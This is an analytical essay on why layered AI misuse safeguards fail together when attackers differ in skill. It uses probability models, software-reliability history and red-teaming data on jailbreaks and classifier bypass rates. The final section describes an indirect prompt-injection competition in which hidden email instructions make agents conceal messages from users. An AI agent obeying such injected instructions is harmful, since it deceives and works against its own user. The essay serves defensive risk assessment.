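# Why adaptive attackers make layered AI misuse safeguards fail together

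## Layered safeguards and the rule that multiplies their bypass rates

Misuse safeguards are measures that AI developers take to try to stop people from using their models to do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's network. No single measure works every time, so developers use several, and an attacker has to get past all of them. Engineers call this defence in depth and often picture it as a stack of Swiss cheese slices, where a hole in one slice is covered by another.

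How much layered safeguards protect depends on whether the layers fail against the same attacks. A common shortcut multiplies the layers' bypass rates together, which assumes that the layers fail independently. That assumption is doubtful because someone who has got past one layer is probably more skilled, better informed or better equipped than most attackers, and so has a better chance of getting past the next layer too.

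### The usual layers

Refusal training is the layer inside the model itself. The developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests, and usually adds adversarial training on inputs written to trick it. Refusals are weak on their own. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says that many widely known methods get around the refusals of most of today's models. Anthropic therefore adds classifiers to its more capable models. These are separate models that read the user's inputs and the main model's outputs in real time and block dangerous content.

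In account monitoring, the developer searches past conversations for abuse, shuts down threads and bans accounts. Developers disagree about how much this adds. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post on the safety of its newest model, lists offline detection and disruption alongside refusals and classifiers. Anthropic has de-emphasised offline monitoring because it did not find it actionable enough.

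Some customers have good reasons to ask dangerous questions, so developers check who they are and then lift some of the restrictions. Anthropic vets these users by hand. One life sciences company can use up to 10,000 exemptions from the classifiers, and a few hundred other users have them, not counting government staff with security clearances. Identity checks are a layer of protection, but they also create a way around the classifiers, because an attacker who steals a trusted customer's access key no longer faces them. Anthropic considers this unlikely but not implausible.

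After the model has answered, the attacker still has to do the work. Anthropic expects that making a biological weapon would take months, and that a non-expert would need dozens of queries over weeks or longer. Experts disagree about how much depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill needed to turn written instructions into results in the lab. Nobody built these hurdles as safeguards, but an estimate of actual harm has to include them, and they count as a last layer in the calculation.

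OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model in September, describes layered safeguards that combine refusals, system-level monitors, and offline detection with thread disruption. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at the "Critical" level for cyberattack capability, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk get a version of the model that refuses a broader range of requests, and only a small group of testers had access to the most advanced cyber functions at first. For biological weapons, OpenAI worries less about a single answer slipping past one layer, because it hypothesises that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help with many steps. It also trains the model's biology refusals separately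 from its classifiers and offline measures "to decorrelate our safeguards", which matters because multiplying bypass rates ignores correlation between safeguards.

### What a bypass rate counts

A jailbreak is an input or strategy that gets a model to give help its developer wants it to refuse. In the Anthropic paper *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) call a jailbreak universal if it consistently gets past the safeguards on a majority of the target questions in a domain. Universal jailbreaks worry developers most, because someone who needs dozens of answers cannot easily find a new trick for each one.

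Developers look for jailbreaks by red-teaming, which means authorising people or other models to attack the system so they can measure and fix its weaknesses. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna et al., 2024) traces the practice to American military simulations in the 1960s. Some tests replay a fixed list of known attacks, while others use an adaptive attacker, who changes method based on how the defence responds.

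The bypass rate of a layer is the share of prompts, attempts or attackers that get past it. These three rates differ because a prompt is one message, an attempt may run over many messages, and an attacker may make hundreds of attempts.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives both a rate per prompt and a rate per attacker for the same kind of defence. Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts, of which 86% succeeded against a Claude model without classifiers and 4.4% against one with them. It then opened a guarded model to the public for a week and challenged people to extract detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Four people got answers to all eight questions, one of them with what Anthropic accepted as a universal jailbreak. That is about 1.2% of participants,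 or 0.3% if only the universal jailbreak counts, and roughly one complete success per 75,000 chats.

The rates differ partly because success meant one harmful answer for a prompt but eight for a participant. The denominator also matters. Anthropic's chart has 339 people passing question one, the same as the total number of participants, which suggests that the total leaves out anyone who failed that question. If so, even the 1.2% is a rate among people who had already shown some ability.

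Cunningham and colleagues count high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. Red-teamers found 13 in 695,000 queries against Anthropic's older classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 against a newer classifier that reads each answer together with the prompt. Jailbreaks that got answers to all eight questions took an average of 27 hours to find against the older system. Red-teamers found only one against the newer system, and it took 100 hours to find.

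OpenAI reports two kinds of figure for Astra's refusals, both measured without the surrounding classifiers. The first is the share of a fixed set of hostile prompts that the model refuses. Older models do worse on this set, as OpenAI expects, because attackers wrote the prompts to beat them. The second comes from giving adaptive attackers n attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

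The success rate per attempt does not determine how many attackers succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^n. At 1% per attempt, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If instead one attacker in a hundred succeeds at every attempt and the rest never do, the rate per attempt is still 1%, but only 1% of attackers succeed. Estimating how many dangerous people will get through therefore requires knowing how success is distributed across attackers, as well as the published rate per attempt.

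### The product rule and the chain rule

Take three layers and count attackers. Write P(1) for the share of all attackers who would get past layer 1, and define P(2) and P(3) in the same way. These are marginal bypass rates. The product rule estimates the joint bypass rate, the share who get past everything, as

P(all) = P(1) × P(2) × P(3).

The exact formula is the chain rule of probability:

P(all) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2).

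The later terms are conditional bypass rates. For example, P(2 given 1) is the share of attackers who get past layer 2 among those who got past layer 1. The chain rule always holds. With two layers, the product rule gives the same answer only if the layers are independent, meaning that getting past one doesn't change the chance of getting past the other. With three or more layers, the two rules could also agree by coincidence, if one dependence cancelled another.

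The product of the layers' bypass rates can be very different from the share of attackers who get past every layer. Suppose each of three layers lets through 1% of all attackers. By the product rule, one attacker in a million gets past all three. But the same 1% of attackers could get past every layer, which would make the true rate one in a hundred, ten thousand times higher. That is the maximum, because no more attackers can pass all the layers than pass the strictest one. The true rate could also be zero, if nobody who passes one layer can pass another. The marginal rate is 1% at every layer in all four rows below.

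| Past layer 1 | Past layer 2, of those past layer 1 | Past layer 3, of those past layers 1 and 2 | Past all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 10% | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 10% | 50% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1% | 100% | 100% | 1 in 100 |

Quite modest dependence is enough to move an estimate a long way. For two layers that face the same input, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write the exact joint rate as

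p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the marginal rates and ρ is the correlation between the two layers' failures. The product rule is the special case ρ = 0. With both rates at 1% and a correlation of only 0.1, the joint rate is about 0.11%, eleven times the product. The lower the marginal rates, the more the second term dominates, so the product rule is least reliable for the strong safeguards that developers most want to rely on.

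A second layer still helps whenever it stops anything that the first lets through, as Alotaibi and Ahmed point out. In Anthropic's test with 10,000 prompts, the classifiers let through about 5% of the prompts that refusals had missed (4.4 of every 86). This assumes that the prompts that beat the guarded model were a subset of those that beat the bare model, which is nearly certain. The low conditional bypass rate was measured on a fixed list of prompts, so it may not hold for attackers who learn from failed attempts and try again.

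### Where the multiplication appears

Published advice sometimes assumes independence without testing for it. Verma and colleagues recommend stacking several guardrails, on the Swiss cheese model, because they expect the mistakes of different defences "are likely to be uncorrelated". Alotaibi and Ahmed cite that sentence as an example, and observe that researchers in language-model security had recommended stacking without measuring independence for any pair of safeguards.

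*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) multiplies the failure probabilities of several safety techniques and gets one in ten billion, assuming they fail independently. It then discusses whether the techniques would fail together. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, work an example with invented detection rates. The model refuses 60% of one type of attack, an input classifier stops 70% and an output filter stops 50%, so 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 6% gets through. They then list ways this calculation can fail. Two layers from the same model family may be fooled by the same input, and two classifiers that cannot read Telugu in Latin script will both miss an attack written in it. An attack may also break through the boundary between two components, leaving the system with a single layer.

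*CivicShield* (2026), a design for protecting government chatbots, also multiplies bypass rates, but it then corrects the result because several of its layers depend on the same understanding of meaning. The correction moves the estimate from the product towards the bypass rate of the worst single layer, by an amount the user chooses. For three layers with 1% bypass rates, a halfway setting raises the estimate from one in a million to one in ten thousand.

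Safety engineers have known about this problem for much longer. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a paper on protection against accidents at the Large Hadron Collider, notes that when independent failures are rare, even a small common cause can dominate the total. For example, if three barriers each fail 1% of the time independently, and one event in ten thousand disables all three at once, that event accounts for about 99% of complete failures.

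The same reasoning can appear without numbers. Anthropic considers an attacker who buys a secret universal jailbreak on the black market. The seller would have to deal only with buyers who will not report it, the attacker would have to be one of those buyers, and the purchase would add to the risk of detection. Anthropic judges this combination unlikely, and it may well be. But someone with a history of buying stolen credentials would presumably find all of these conditions easier to meet, so their probabilities should not be multiplied as if they were independent.

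### The claim, in four premises

Most of these warnings concern features that safeguards share, such as training data or a common blind spot. Training safeguards separately, as OpenAI does for Astra, is a sensible response, but it does not address another source of dependence, the attacker. The argument that the product rule therefore understates misuse risk has four premises.

1. Attackers differ in ability, knowledge, tools and persistence. Against one of Anthropic's newer systems, participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak, but Cunningham and colleagues report that expert red-teamers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.
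2. The same traits help at several layers. Patience and technical skill plausibly help a person to get around a refusal, to get around a classifier and to avoid a ban.
3. One attacker, or one group working together, must get past all the layers to cause the harm.
4. Published bypass rates are averages over a mixed population of attackers, or over a fixed set of attacks.

If all four premises hold, each layer removes more of the weak attackers than the strong ones, so the next layer faces a more capable group than the one used to measure its published rate. Its conditional bypass rate is then higher than its marginal rate, and multiplying the marginal rates gives too low an overall rate. The size of this error depends on how much attackers vary in ability and how far the same abilities help at successive layers. The second premise is the most open to doubt, especially at the last step, because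 skill at wording prompts may be of little use in a laboratory. For that pair of layers, multiplication could be roughly right.

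## Attacker skill as a hidden variable behind every layer

Software engineers met the same problem in the 1980s. They hoped to make the programs in aircraft, railways and nuclear plants more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, then running the versions side by side and taking a majority vote on the outputs. They called this N-version programming, and its appeal came from the product rule. If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand, and fail independently, both will fail on only one input in a million.

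The programs did not fail independently, and the reason also applies to misuse safeguards. Some inputs are hard for nearly every programmer, just as some attackers are a threat to nearly every layer. Input difficulty and attacker skill each affect all the components at once, but nobody measures them, and they don't show up in average failure rates.

### Separately written programs that fail together

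Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reported the first experiment designed to test for independence. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification, for a simple anti-missile system that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and checked the outputs against a trusted reference program.

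Of the 27 programs, six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, compared with about 127 expected if failures were independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that reworks the data. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once. Some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, for example, more than one student tested for an angle of zero degrees and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. A shared education did not explain the joint failures, because the common faults in Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities.

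Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than independent failures would imply, not that it is useless, and they warned that their result might not extend to other programs. Supporters of the method still criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that some critics had described the experiment inaccurately.

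Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students and got a similar result. Among the 48 programs that passed the acceptance tests, two or more failed together on 429 inputs out of a million, against about 115 expected if failures were independent. The agents used models from several companies and wrote in three programming languages, yet many of them made the same geometrical mistake. Voting still helped, though less than it would have if failures were independent. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, while a majority vote among three failed on 131.

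Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA report that came out shortly before Knight and Leveson's results, had already explained why separate development does not produce independent failures. They define θ(x) as the share of programmers, out of everyone who might write the program, whose version would fail on input x. Now pick two programs at random, with no contact between their writers. On a particular input x, both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x). On a randomly chosen input, the chance that both fail is the average of θ(x)² over all inputs, and the average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance:

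P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The product rule gives the square of the average. The variance measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee think unlikely in most applications.

They illustrate this with two coins. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% of the time under another. Someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins under it. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so the product rule gives a 25% chance of two tails. The true chance is the average of 16% and 36%, which is 26%. The coins don't influence each other, but their results are dependent because they share a condition.

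The gap in the coin example is tiny because 40% and 60% are close together. It grows when failures are rare on average but common on a few inputs. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example with five possible inputs. One makes up 99% of the traffic, and no program fails on it. Between 10% and 70% of programs fail on each of the other four. On average, a randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of the traffic. Two such programs fail together on 0.37% of it, whereas the product rule gives 0.0034%, about 110 times too low.

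Eckhardt and Lee's result is relevant to OpenAI's policy of training Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers. The result assumes the ideal version of that policy, in which the developers have no contact at all, and the failures are still correlated because both components face the same inputs.

### From inputs to attackers

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, brought this mathematics to computer security. Their example is a pair of intrusion detection systems, programs that watch a network for signs of a break-in. System A misses attack x with probability θA(x), and system B misses it with probability θB(x). Attack x turns up with probability P(x). If the two systems fail independently on any given attack, then the chance that both miss the next attack is

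P(both miss) = Σ P(x) θA(x) θB(x) = QA × QB + cov(θA, θB).

QA and QB are the average miss rates, weighted by how often each attack occurs. The formula follows from the definition of covariance, which is the average of θA × θB minus QA × QB. The covariance is positive when A and B tend to miss the same attacks. Littlewood and Strigini report that in some of the earlier software experiments it was far larger than QA × QB.

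Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability applies even to deliberate attacks, because it describes the defender's uncertainty about who will attack next and how. They are responding to some security engineers who object that it doesn't apply, since attackers choose what they do.

For misuse, it is more useful to average over attackers than over attacks, as we have done so far, because what matters is whether the same person or group gets past every layer. Littlewood (1996) described a similar idea for hardware in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*. The usual question is whether two pumps will both fail in the same harsh conditions, but Littlewood also considered whether one pump will fail in two different sets of conditions. A pump that has failed once is probably weak, so it is more likely than average to fail the next time. In the same way, an attacker who has got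 past one layer is probably strong, and so more likely than average to get past the next.

Let s stand for an attacker's skill, in the broad sense that includes knowledge, tools and persistence. Let P(s) be the share of attackers with skill s, and let θA(s) and θB(s) be the chances that such an attacker gets past layers A and B. Suppose, generously, that the layers are independent for any one attacker, so that someone with skill s gets past both with probability θA(s) × θB(s). Averaging over attackers gives the same identity:

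joint bypass rate = Σ P(s) θA(s) θB(s) = QA × QB + cov(θA, θB).

QA and QB are now the marginal bypass rates of layers A and B, counted per attacker. The product rule omits the covariance, which here measures whether attackers who do well against A also do well against B.

It is easy to show that the covariance is positive whenever skill helps at both layers. Pick two attackers at random, with skills s and t, and multiply the difference in their chances at A by the difference in their chances at B:

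[θA(s) − θA(t)] × [θB(s) − θB(t)].

If skill helps at both layers, the more skilled of two attackers has the better chance at each. The differences between their chances at the two layers then have the same sign, so the product of those differences is positive. Expanding this product and averaging over all pairs of attackers gives exactly twice the covariance, so the covariance must be positive too. It would be zero only if all attackers had the same chance at one of the layers. The same argument covers a third layer, because the chance of getting past the first two also rises with skill, and so covaries positively with the chance of getting past the third.

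The conditional bypass rate follows by dividing the joint rate by QA:

P(B given A) = QB + cov(θA, θB) / QA.

When each attacker finds the two layers equally hard, this becomes the mean plus the variance divided by the mean, the form Littlewood derives. Strong first layers are deceptive because the covariance is divided by QA. The fewer attackers the first layer lets through, the smaller QA is, and the further the next layer's conditional rate can rise above its marginal rate.

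This argument makes two assumptions. The first is that skill is a single quantity that helps at every layer. If attackers who are good at one layer tend to be bad at the next, the covariance is negative and the product rule overstates the risk. The second is that the layers are independent for any one attacker, which favors the product rule. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a group of servers. An attacker who must guess a separate password for each server has to repeat the work every time, but one who finds a back door common to all the servers has almost nothing left to do after the first. Similarly, a jailbreak that beats two layers at once makes them dependent even for a single attacker, which adds to the joint rate on top of the covariance from skill.

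### A thousand attackers and three layers

To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model protected by three layers of safeguards. Of these, 940 are novices with a 0.5% chance of getting past any one layer, 50 are skilled attackers with a 20% chance, and 10 are experts with an 80% chance. For any one person, the outcome at one layer does not affect the outcome at the next.

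Each layer has the same marginal bypass rate. Out of 1,000 attackers, an average of 4.7 novices, 10 skilled attackers and 8 experts would get past any one layer, a total of 22.7, or 2.27%. By the product rule, the share who get past all three layers is 0.0227 cubed, or about 12 in a million, which is 0.012 people out of 1,000.

The true figure comes from following each group through the layers separately. The numbers in the table are averages, so they include fractions of a person.

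| | Novices | Skilled | Experts | Total | Bypass rate of the layer just passed | Experts' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 940 | 50 | 10 | 1,000 | | 1% |
| Past layer 1 | 4.7 | 10 | 8 | 22.7 | 2.3% | 35% |
| Past layer 2 | 0.02 | 2 | 6.4 | 8.4 | 37% | 76% |
| Past layer 3 | 0.0001 | 0.4 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 66% | 93% |

On average, 5.5 attackers get past every layer, about 470 times as many as the product rule gives. If the attackers act separately, the chance that at least one gets through is above 99.9%, whereas the product rule gives a little over 1%.

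The conditional bypass rate rose from 2.3% at the first layer to 37% at the second and 66% at the third only because the mix of attackers reaching each layer changed, while the layers' strength and each attacker's skill stayed the same. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the experts' share of the group after a layer is their share before it, times an expert's chance of getting past, divided by the whole group's bypass rate. For the first layer, that is 1% × 80% / 2.27%, or 35%. Repeating the calculation with a starting share of 35% and a group bypass rate of 37% gives 76% after the second layer, and repeating it again gives 93% after the third.

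Novices make up 94% of the attackers at the start and fewer than one in a thousand of those who finish. The share of the 50 skilled attackers also falls, from 44% of those past the first layer to 7% of those past the third. The ten experts decide the outcome, but a test on the general population would barely detect them. Replacing five of them with novices would lower the marginal rate only from 2.27% to 1.87%, but it would cut the number of attackers who get past all three layers from 5.5 to 3.0.

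The identity gives the same 0.84% as the table for the first two layers. The product of the marginal rates contributes 0.05%, and the variance of the bypass chance across the 1,000 people contributes 0.79%, more than fifteen times as much. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's formula, this corresponds to a correlation ρ of about 0.36 between the two layers.

Marginal rates can also mislead developers about which improvement to make. If one team makes every layer perfect against novices and changes nothing else, the marginal rate falls to 1.80%, but the number of people who get past every layer stays at 5.5. If another team leaves novices alone and halves the experts' chance at each layer, from 80% to 40%, the marginal rate falls to 1.87%. That is a slightly smaller improvement by that measure, but only about 1.0 person now gets through. Littlewood raises a similar worry about hardware, that a lot of work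 to make single components more reliable might do little about the failures they share.

Adding layers runs into the same limit. Under the product rule, the third layer in the example would divide the number of successful attackers by 44, but it actually stops only about a third of those who reach it. A fourth layer of the same kind would stop about a quarter. After more layers, almost all the remaining attackers are experts, so each new layer stops only about a fifth of them. Eckhardt and Lee found a comparable limit for systems in which several versions of a program vote on the output. If more than half of programmers would get certain inputs wrong, adding versions moves the failure rate towards the frequency of those inputs, not towards zero.

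The third layer doesn't have to depend on the same skill, however. Suppose it is laboratory work, where skill with prompts makes no difference, so all three groups get past it at a rate of 2.27%. Then 0.19 people succeed on average, which is 16 times the product rule's figure instead of 470 times. The product rule still understates how many people get past both of the first two layers, but the third layer adds nothing to that error.

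The table's estimates come from multiplying the rates within each group, then adding up the groups. The product rule instead averages the rates first and then multiplies. For intrusion detection, Littlewood and Strigini also recommend sorting attacks into types and multiplying within each type before combining them. They urge testers to publish results for each type instead of one average over an arbitrary mixture. Grouping removes the product rule's underestimate only if the members of each group are alike. If some experts are much better than others, the covariance inside the expert group is also positive, and even the grouped estimate is too low.

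They also give an upper limit that doesn't require independence. Within each group, the share that gets past both layers can't exceed the share that gets past the stricter one, so the joint rate is at most the sum of those smaller shares, weighted by group size. This doesn't help in the example because all the layers are equally strict for each group, so the limit is just the 22.7 people who get past one layer. It becomes useful when the groups that do well against one layer do badly against another.

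### A continuous range of skill

Real attackers don't fall into three groups, and the result doesn't depend on having a group of experts who nearly always succeed. A beta distribution, a standard way to describe a quantity between 0 and 1, can give each attacker a different chance of bypassing a layer. It has two parameters, a and b, and its mean is a / (a + b). With a = 0.1 and b = 9.9, the mean bypass rate is 1%, but about two-thirds of attackers have less than a 0.1% chance of getting past a layer, and about 2.4% have better than a 10% chance.

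If each attacker has the same chance at all three layers, the joint bypass rate is the average of the cube of that chance, and for a beta distribution this has an exact formula:

[a / (a + b)] × [(a + 1) / (a + b + 1)] × [(a + 2) / (a + b + 2)] = 0.1/10 × 1.1/11 × 2.1/12.

The factors are conditional bypass rates of 1% at the first layer, 10% at the second and 17.5% at the third. With this distribution, each success adds 1 to a, so selection is easy to follow. The joint rate is 1.75 in 10,000, 175 times the one in a million that the product rule gives.

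For two identical layers the understatement has a short formula for any distribution of skill. Dividing the true joint rate by the product gives

1 + variance / mean².

Here the variance is 0.0009 and the square of the mean is 0.0001, so two layers let through ten times as many attackers as multiplying their average bypass rates would predict. This factor depends on the spread of skill relative to the average bypass rate. The distributions below all have a mean of 1% and differ only in how widely attackers vary around it.

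| a and b | Standard deviation of attackers' bypass chances | Understatement, two layers | Understatement, three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 990 | 0.3% | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| 1 and 99 | 1% | 2 times | 5.8 times |
| 0.1 and 9.9 | 3% | 10 times | 175 times |
| 0.01 and 0.99 | 7% | 50 times | about 3,400 times |

A developer who knew only that each layer lets through 1% of attackers could not tell these four cases apart. Multiplying the rates is nearly right in the top row but wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 in the bottom row. The product rule assumes that the spread is zero. Eckhardt and Lee made the same point about programs, where replacing a varying failure rate with its average amounts to assuming that every input is equally hard.

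### When the error cannot be large

Multiplying the layers' bypass rates does not always understate risk by orders of magnitude. The joint bypass rate cannot exceed the rate for the strictest layer. If three layers each have a marginal bypass rate of p and skill helps at every layer, the true joint rate is between p³ and p, so multiplying understates it by a factor of at most 1/p².

With three layers at 50%, the product rule gives 12.5% and the true rate can't exceed 50%, so the rule understates the true rate by at most a factor of 4. At 10% per layer, the maximum factor is 100. In the example with 1,000 attackers, where the marginal rate is 2.27%, the maximum is about 1,900 and the actual factor is 470. The understatement reaches its maximum only if a few attackers always succeed and everyone else always fails.

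The product rule can be off by orders of magnitude only if the layers stop most people and a small minority do far better than the rest. A low bypass rate alone is not enough. If half of attackers have a 1% chance of getting past each layer and the other half have a 3% chance, the average is 2%, and three layers let through only 1.75 times as many people as the product rule gives.

The product rule can still be wrong by enough to matter when layers are weak. Suppose a developer has three layers that each miss 50% of attacks, and needs fewer than 20% of attacks to get past all three. The product rule gives 12.5%, which looks safe, but the true rate could be as high as 50%. The rule underestimates the rate by at most a factor of four here, so an argument for conditional rates that starts from layers like these shouldn't claim an error of hundreds of times.

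### The same selection in mortality statistics

Demographers deal with the same effect when they study death rates. Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979), in *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, built life tables for populations whose members differ in their capacity for a long life, a hidden difference that demographers call frailty. Frail people tend to die earlier, so the survivors at each age are hardier on average than the group they were born into. In the usual model, each person's risk of death is a shared baseline for that age multiplied by their own frailty, and the group's death rate is the baseline multiplied by the average frailty of the survivors. That average falls as the group ages, so the group's death rate rises more slowly than any one person's risk. Vaupel and colleagues conclude that ordinary life tables, which ignore frailty,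 underestimate how fast individuals age.

Getting past a layer corresponds to surviving another year. Each layer stops mostly weak attackers, as each year removes mostly frail people, so the survivors' average chances improve although no individual has changed. *The Deviant Dynamics*, a 1985 chapter that builds on this work, examines how a group's observed death rate over time relates to each member's risk. The equivalent question for safeguards is how the observed bypass rate at each layer relates to a particular attacker's chances. In both fields, the group's rate is a poor guide to the individual's.

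Vaupel and colleagues also find that ordinary methods exaggerate how much a health or safety measure would add to life expectancy. The people it saves tend to be frailer than average, so they are likely to die of something else fairly soon. Similarly, most of the attackers a safeguard layer stops would have failed at a later layer anyway. In the example, the first layer stops 977 of the 1,000 attackers but prevents only about three successful attacks, because 5.5 attackers get through all three layers and 8.4 would get through the last two alone.

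The comparison also shows that it is hard to infer the cause from the rates. In mortality data, ageing raises each person's risk while selection lowers the group's average risk, so the two partly cancel. Among attackers, selection and learning both raise the conditional bypass rate. Conditional rates of 2.3%, 37% and 66% could come from the mixed population in the table, or from 1,000 equally able people who improve quickly with practice. Testing everyone's skill before the first layer would help separate the two explanations, because under selection the people who eventually get through would already score higher at the start.

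## Evidence that attackers differ and that past success predicts later success

The example with 1,000 attackers used invented chances of success for its novices and experts. The size of the product rule's error in practice depends on how much real attackers differ and whether those who beat one barrier tend to beat the next. Evidence on both points comes from a public hacking competition, the red-teaming of Anthropic's classifiers, and experiments in which AI models attack each other. None of these tested one group of people against a full set of safeguards in order, so each provides only partial evidence.

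### Who succeeds in an open competition

An AI agent is a model that uses tools to carry out tasks, such as sorting email or editing code. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, to make the agent obey the attacker instead of its user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week competition that tested 13 models against this kind of attack. Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran the competition with support from several AI developers and the British and American government institutes that test AI models. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

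In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and keep the agent's final reply from revealing it. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls one marketing email in the inbox and has to get the agent to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

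The top 50 participants, about a tenth of the total, made about 88% of the attempts and had about the same share of the successes. If the same 50 people led on both counts, they averaged around 4,800 attempts and 150 successes each, while everyone else averaged about 80 attempts and two or three successes.

But on those figures, the top 50 succeeded on about 3% of attempts, no more often than the rest. The competition most clearly shows a large difference in persistence. Persistence helps most when a failed attempt has no penalty, so a layer that bans accounts after a few blocked attempts would remove much of the advantage.

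The equal rates may also hide differences in ability. Participants chose which models and scenarios to attack, so the best may have spent more time on hard targets. They could also test drafts before submitting one for judging, and every draft counts as an attempt. Participants submitted about a quarter of their attempts, and 13% of those submissions succeeded.

The wording of the attacks is better evidence that attackers differ in ability. Dziemian and colleagues grouped the successful attacks by similarity and found five families of near-identical attacks that each worked in at least three scenarios. The largest family had 63 attacks, all written by one participant, and worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Three of the other four families also came from one person each. Someone who has a template like that starts each new scenario with a large advantage over the other participants.

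To count as a success, an attack had to make the agent take the harmful action and then pass a check on the agent's reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the reply check, for an overall success rate of 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were about 2% and 24%. The second figure in each pair is a conditional bypass rate, and it is much higher than the first, but this doesn't show that the same attacks do well at both hurdles. Concealing the action in the reply may simply be easier. There is also no useful marginal rate for comparison, since an agent that ignored the hidden instruction has nothing to conceal.

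### Attacks that beat the strongest model

To test whether attacks transfer between models, Dziemian and colleagues sampled 2,679 successful attacks, with at most nine for each combination of model and scenario, and reran them against all 13 models and two others. The table groups some of these attacks by the model they originally succeeded against.

| Model the attacks had beaten | Attacks rerun | Success against other models | Success against Claude Opus 4.5 |
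|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 44% to 81% | at least 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | 12% to 69% | above 10% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | above 10% | 1% to 5% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 1% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% against weaker models | 0% |

Attacks that had worked on the strongest model often worked on the weaker ones too, but attacks that had worked on a weak model almost never worked on the strongest. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack must exploit a basic weakness in how models follow instructions to work on a strong model, while a simpler trick may be enough for a weak one.

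The original success rates of 0.5% to 8.5% count every attempt, including rough drafts, while the 44% to 81% come from rerunning only attacks that had already worked on some model. Comparing the two ranges therefore doesn't show that beating one model makes an attack ten times as likely to beat another.

A fairer baseline is the success rate of the whole sample. Of all 2,679 attacks, 16% worked against Gemini 3 Pro, one of the two added models. Of the attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, at least 44% worked against it, which is still nearly three times the baseline. Against Qwen3 VL, 53% of the whole sample worked, so even an 81% success rate for the attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 would be only about 1.5 times the baseline.

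A simple check confirms that the original rates and the rerun rates don't describe the same population of attacks. Suppose that the participants had tried every attack on every model. By Bayes' rule, the share of Qwen-beating attacks that also beat Opus 4.5 would then be

P(beats Opus given beats Qwen) = P(beats Qwen given beats Opus) × P(beats Opus) / P(beats Qwen).

The first term on the right is at least 44%, the second is 0.5%, and the third is at most 8.5%, the highest rate for any model. The result is therefore at least 2.6%, or about seven of the 276 attacks, but the rate in the rerun was 0%. This is probably because participants wrote each attack for a particular model. Someone attacking Qwen3 VL could stop improving the attack once it worked, and had no reason to make it good enough for Opus 4.5.

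Scenario difficulty could also explain part of the pattern. Participants beat Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, so the 44 attacks come from a narrow set that may be easier to attack on every model. Eckhardt and Lee described the same effect for programs. Participants could also adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on another, which Dziemian and colleagues warn may have inflated the transfer rates.

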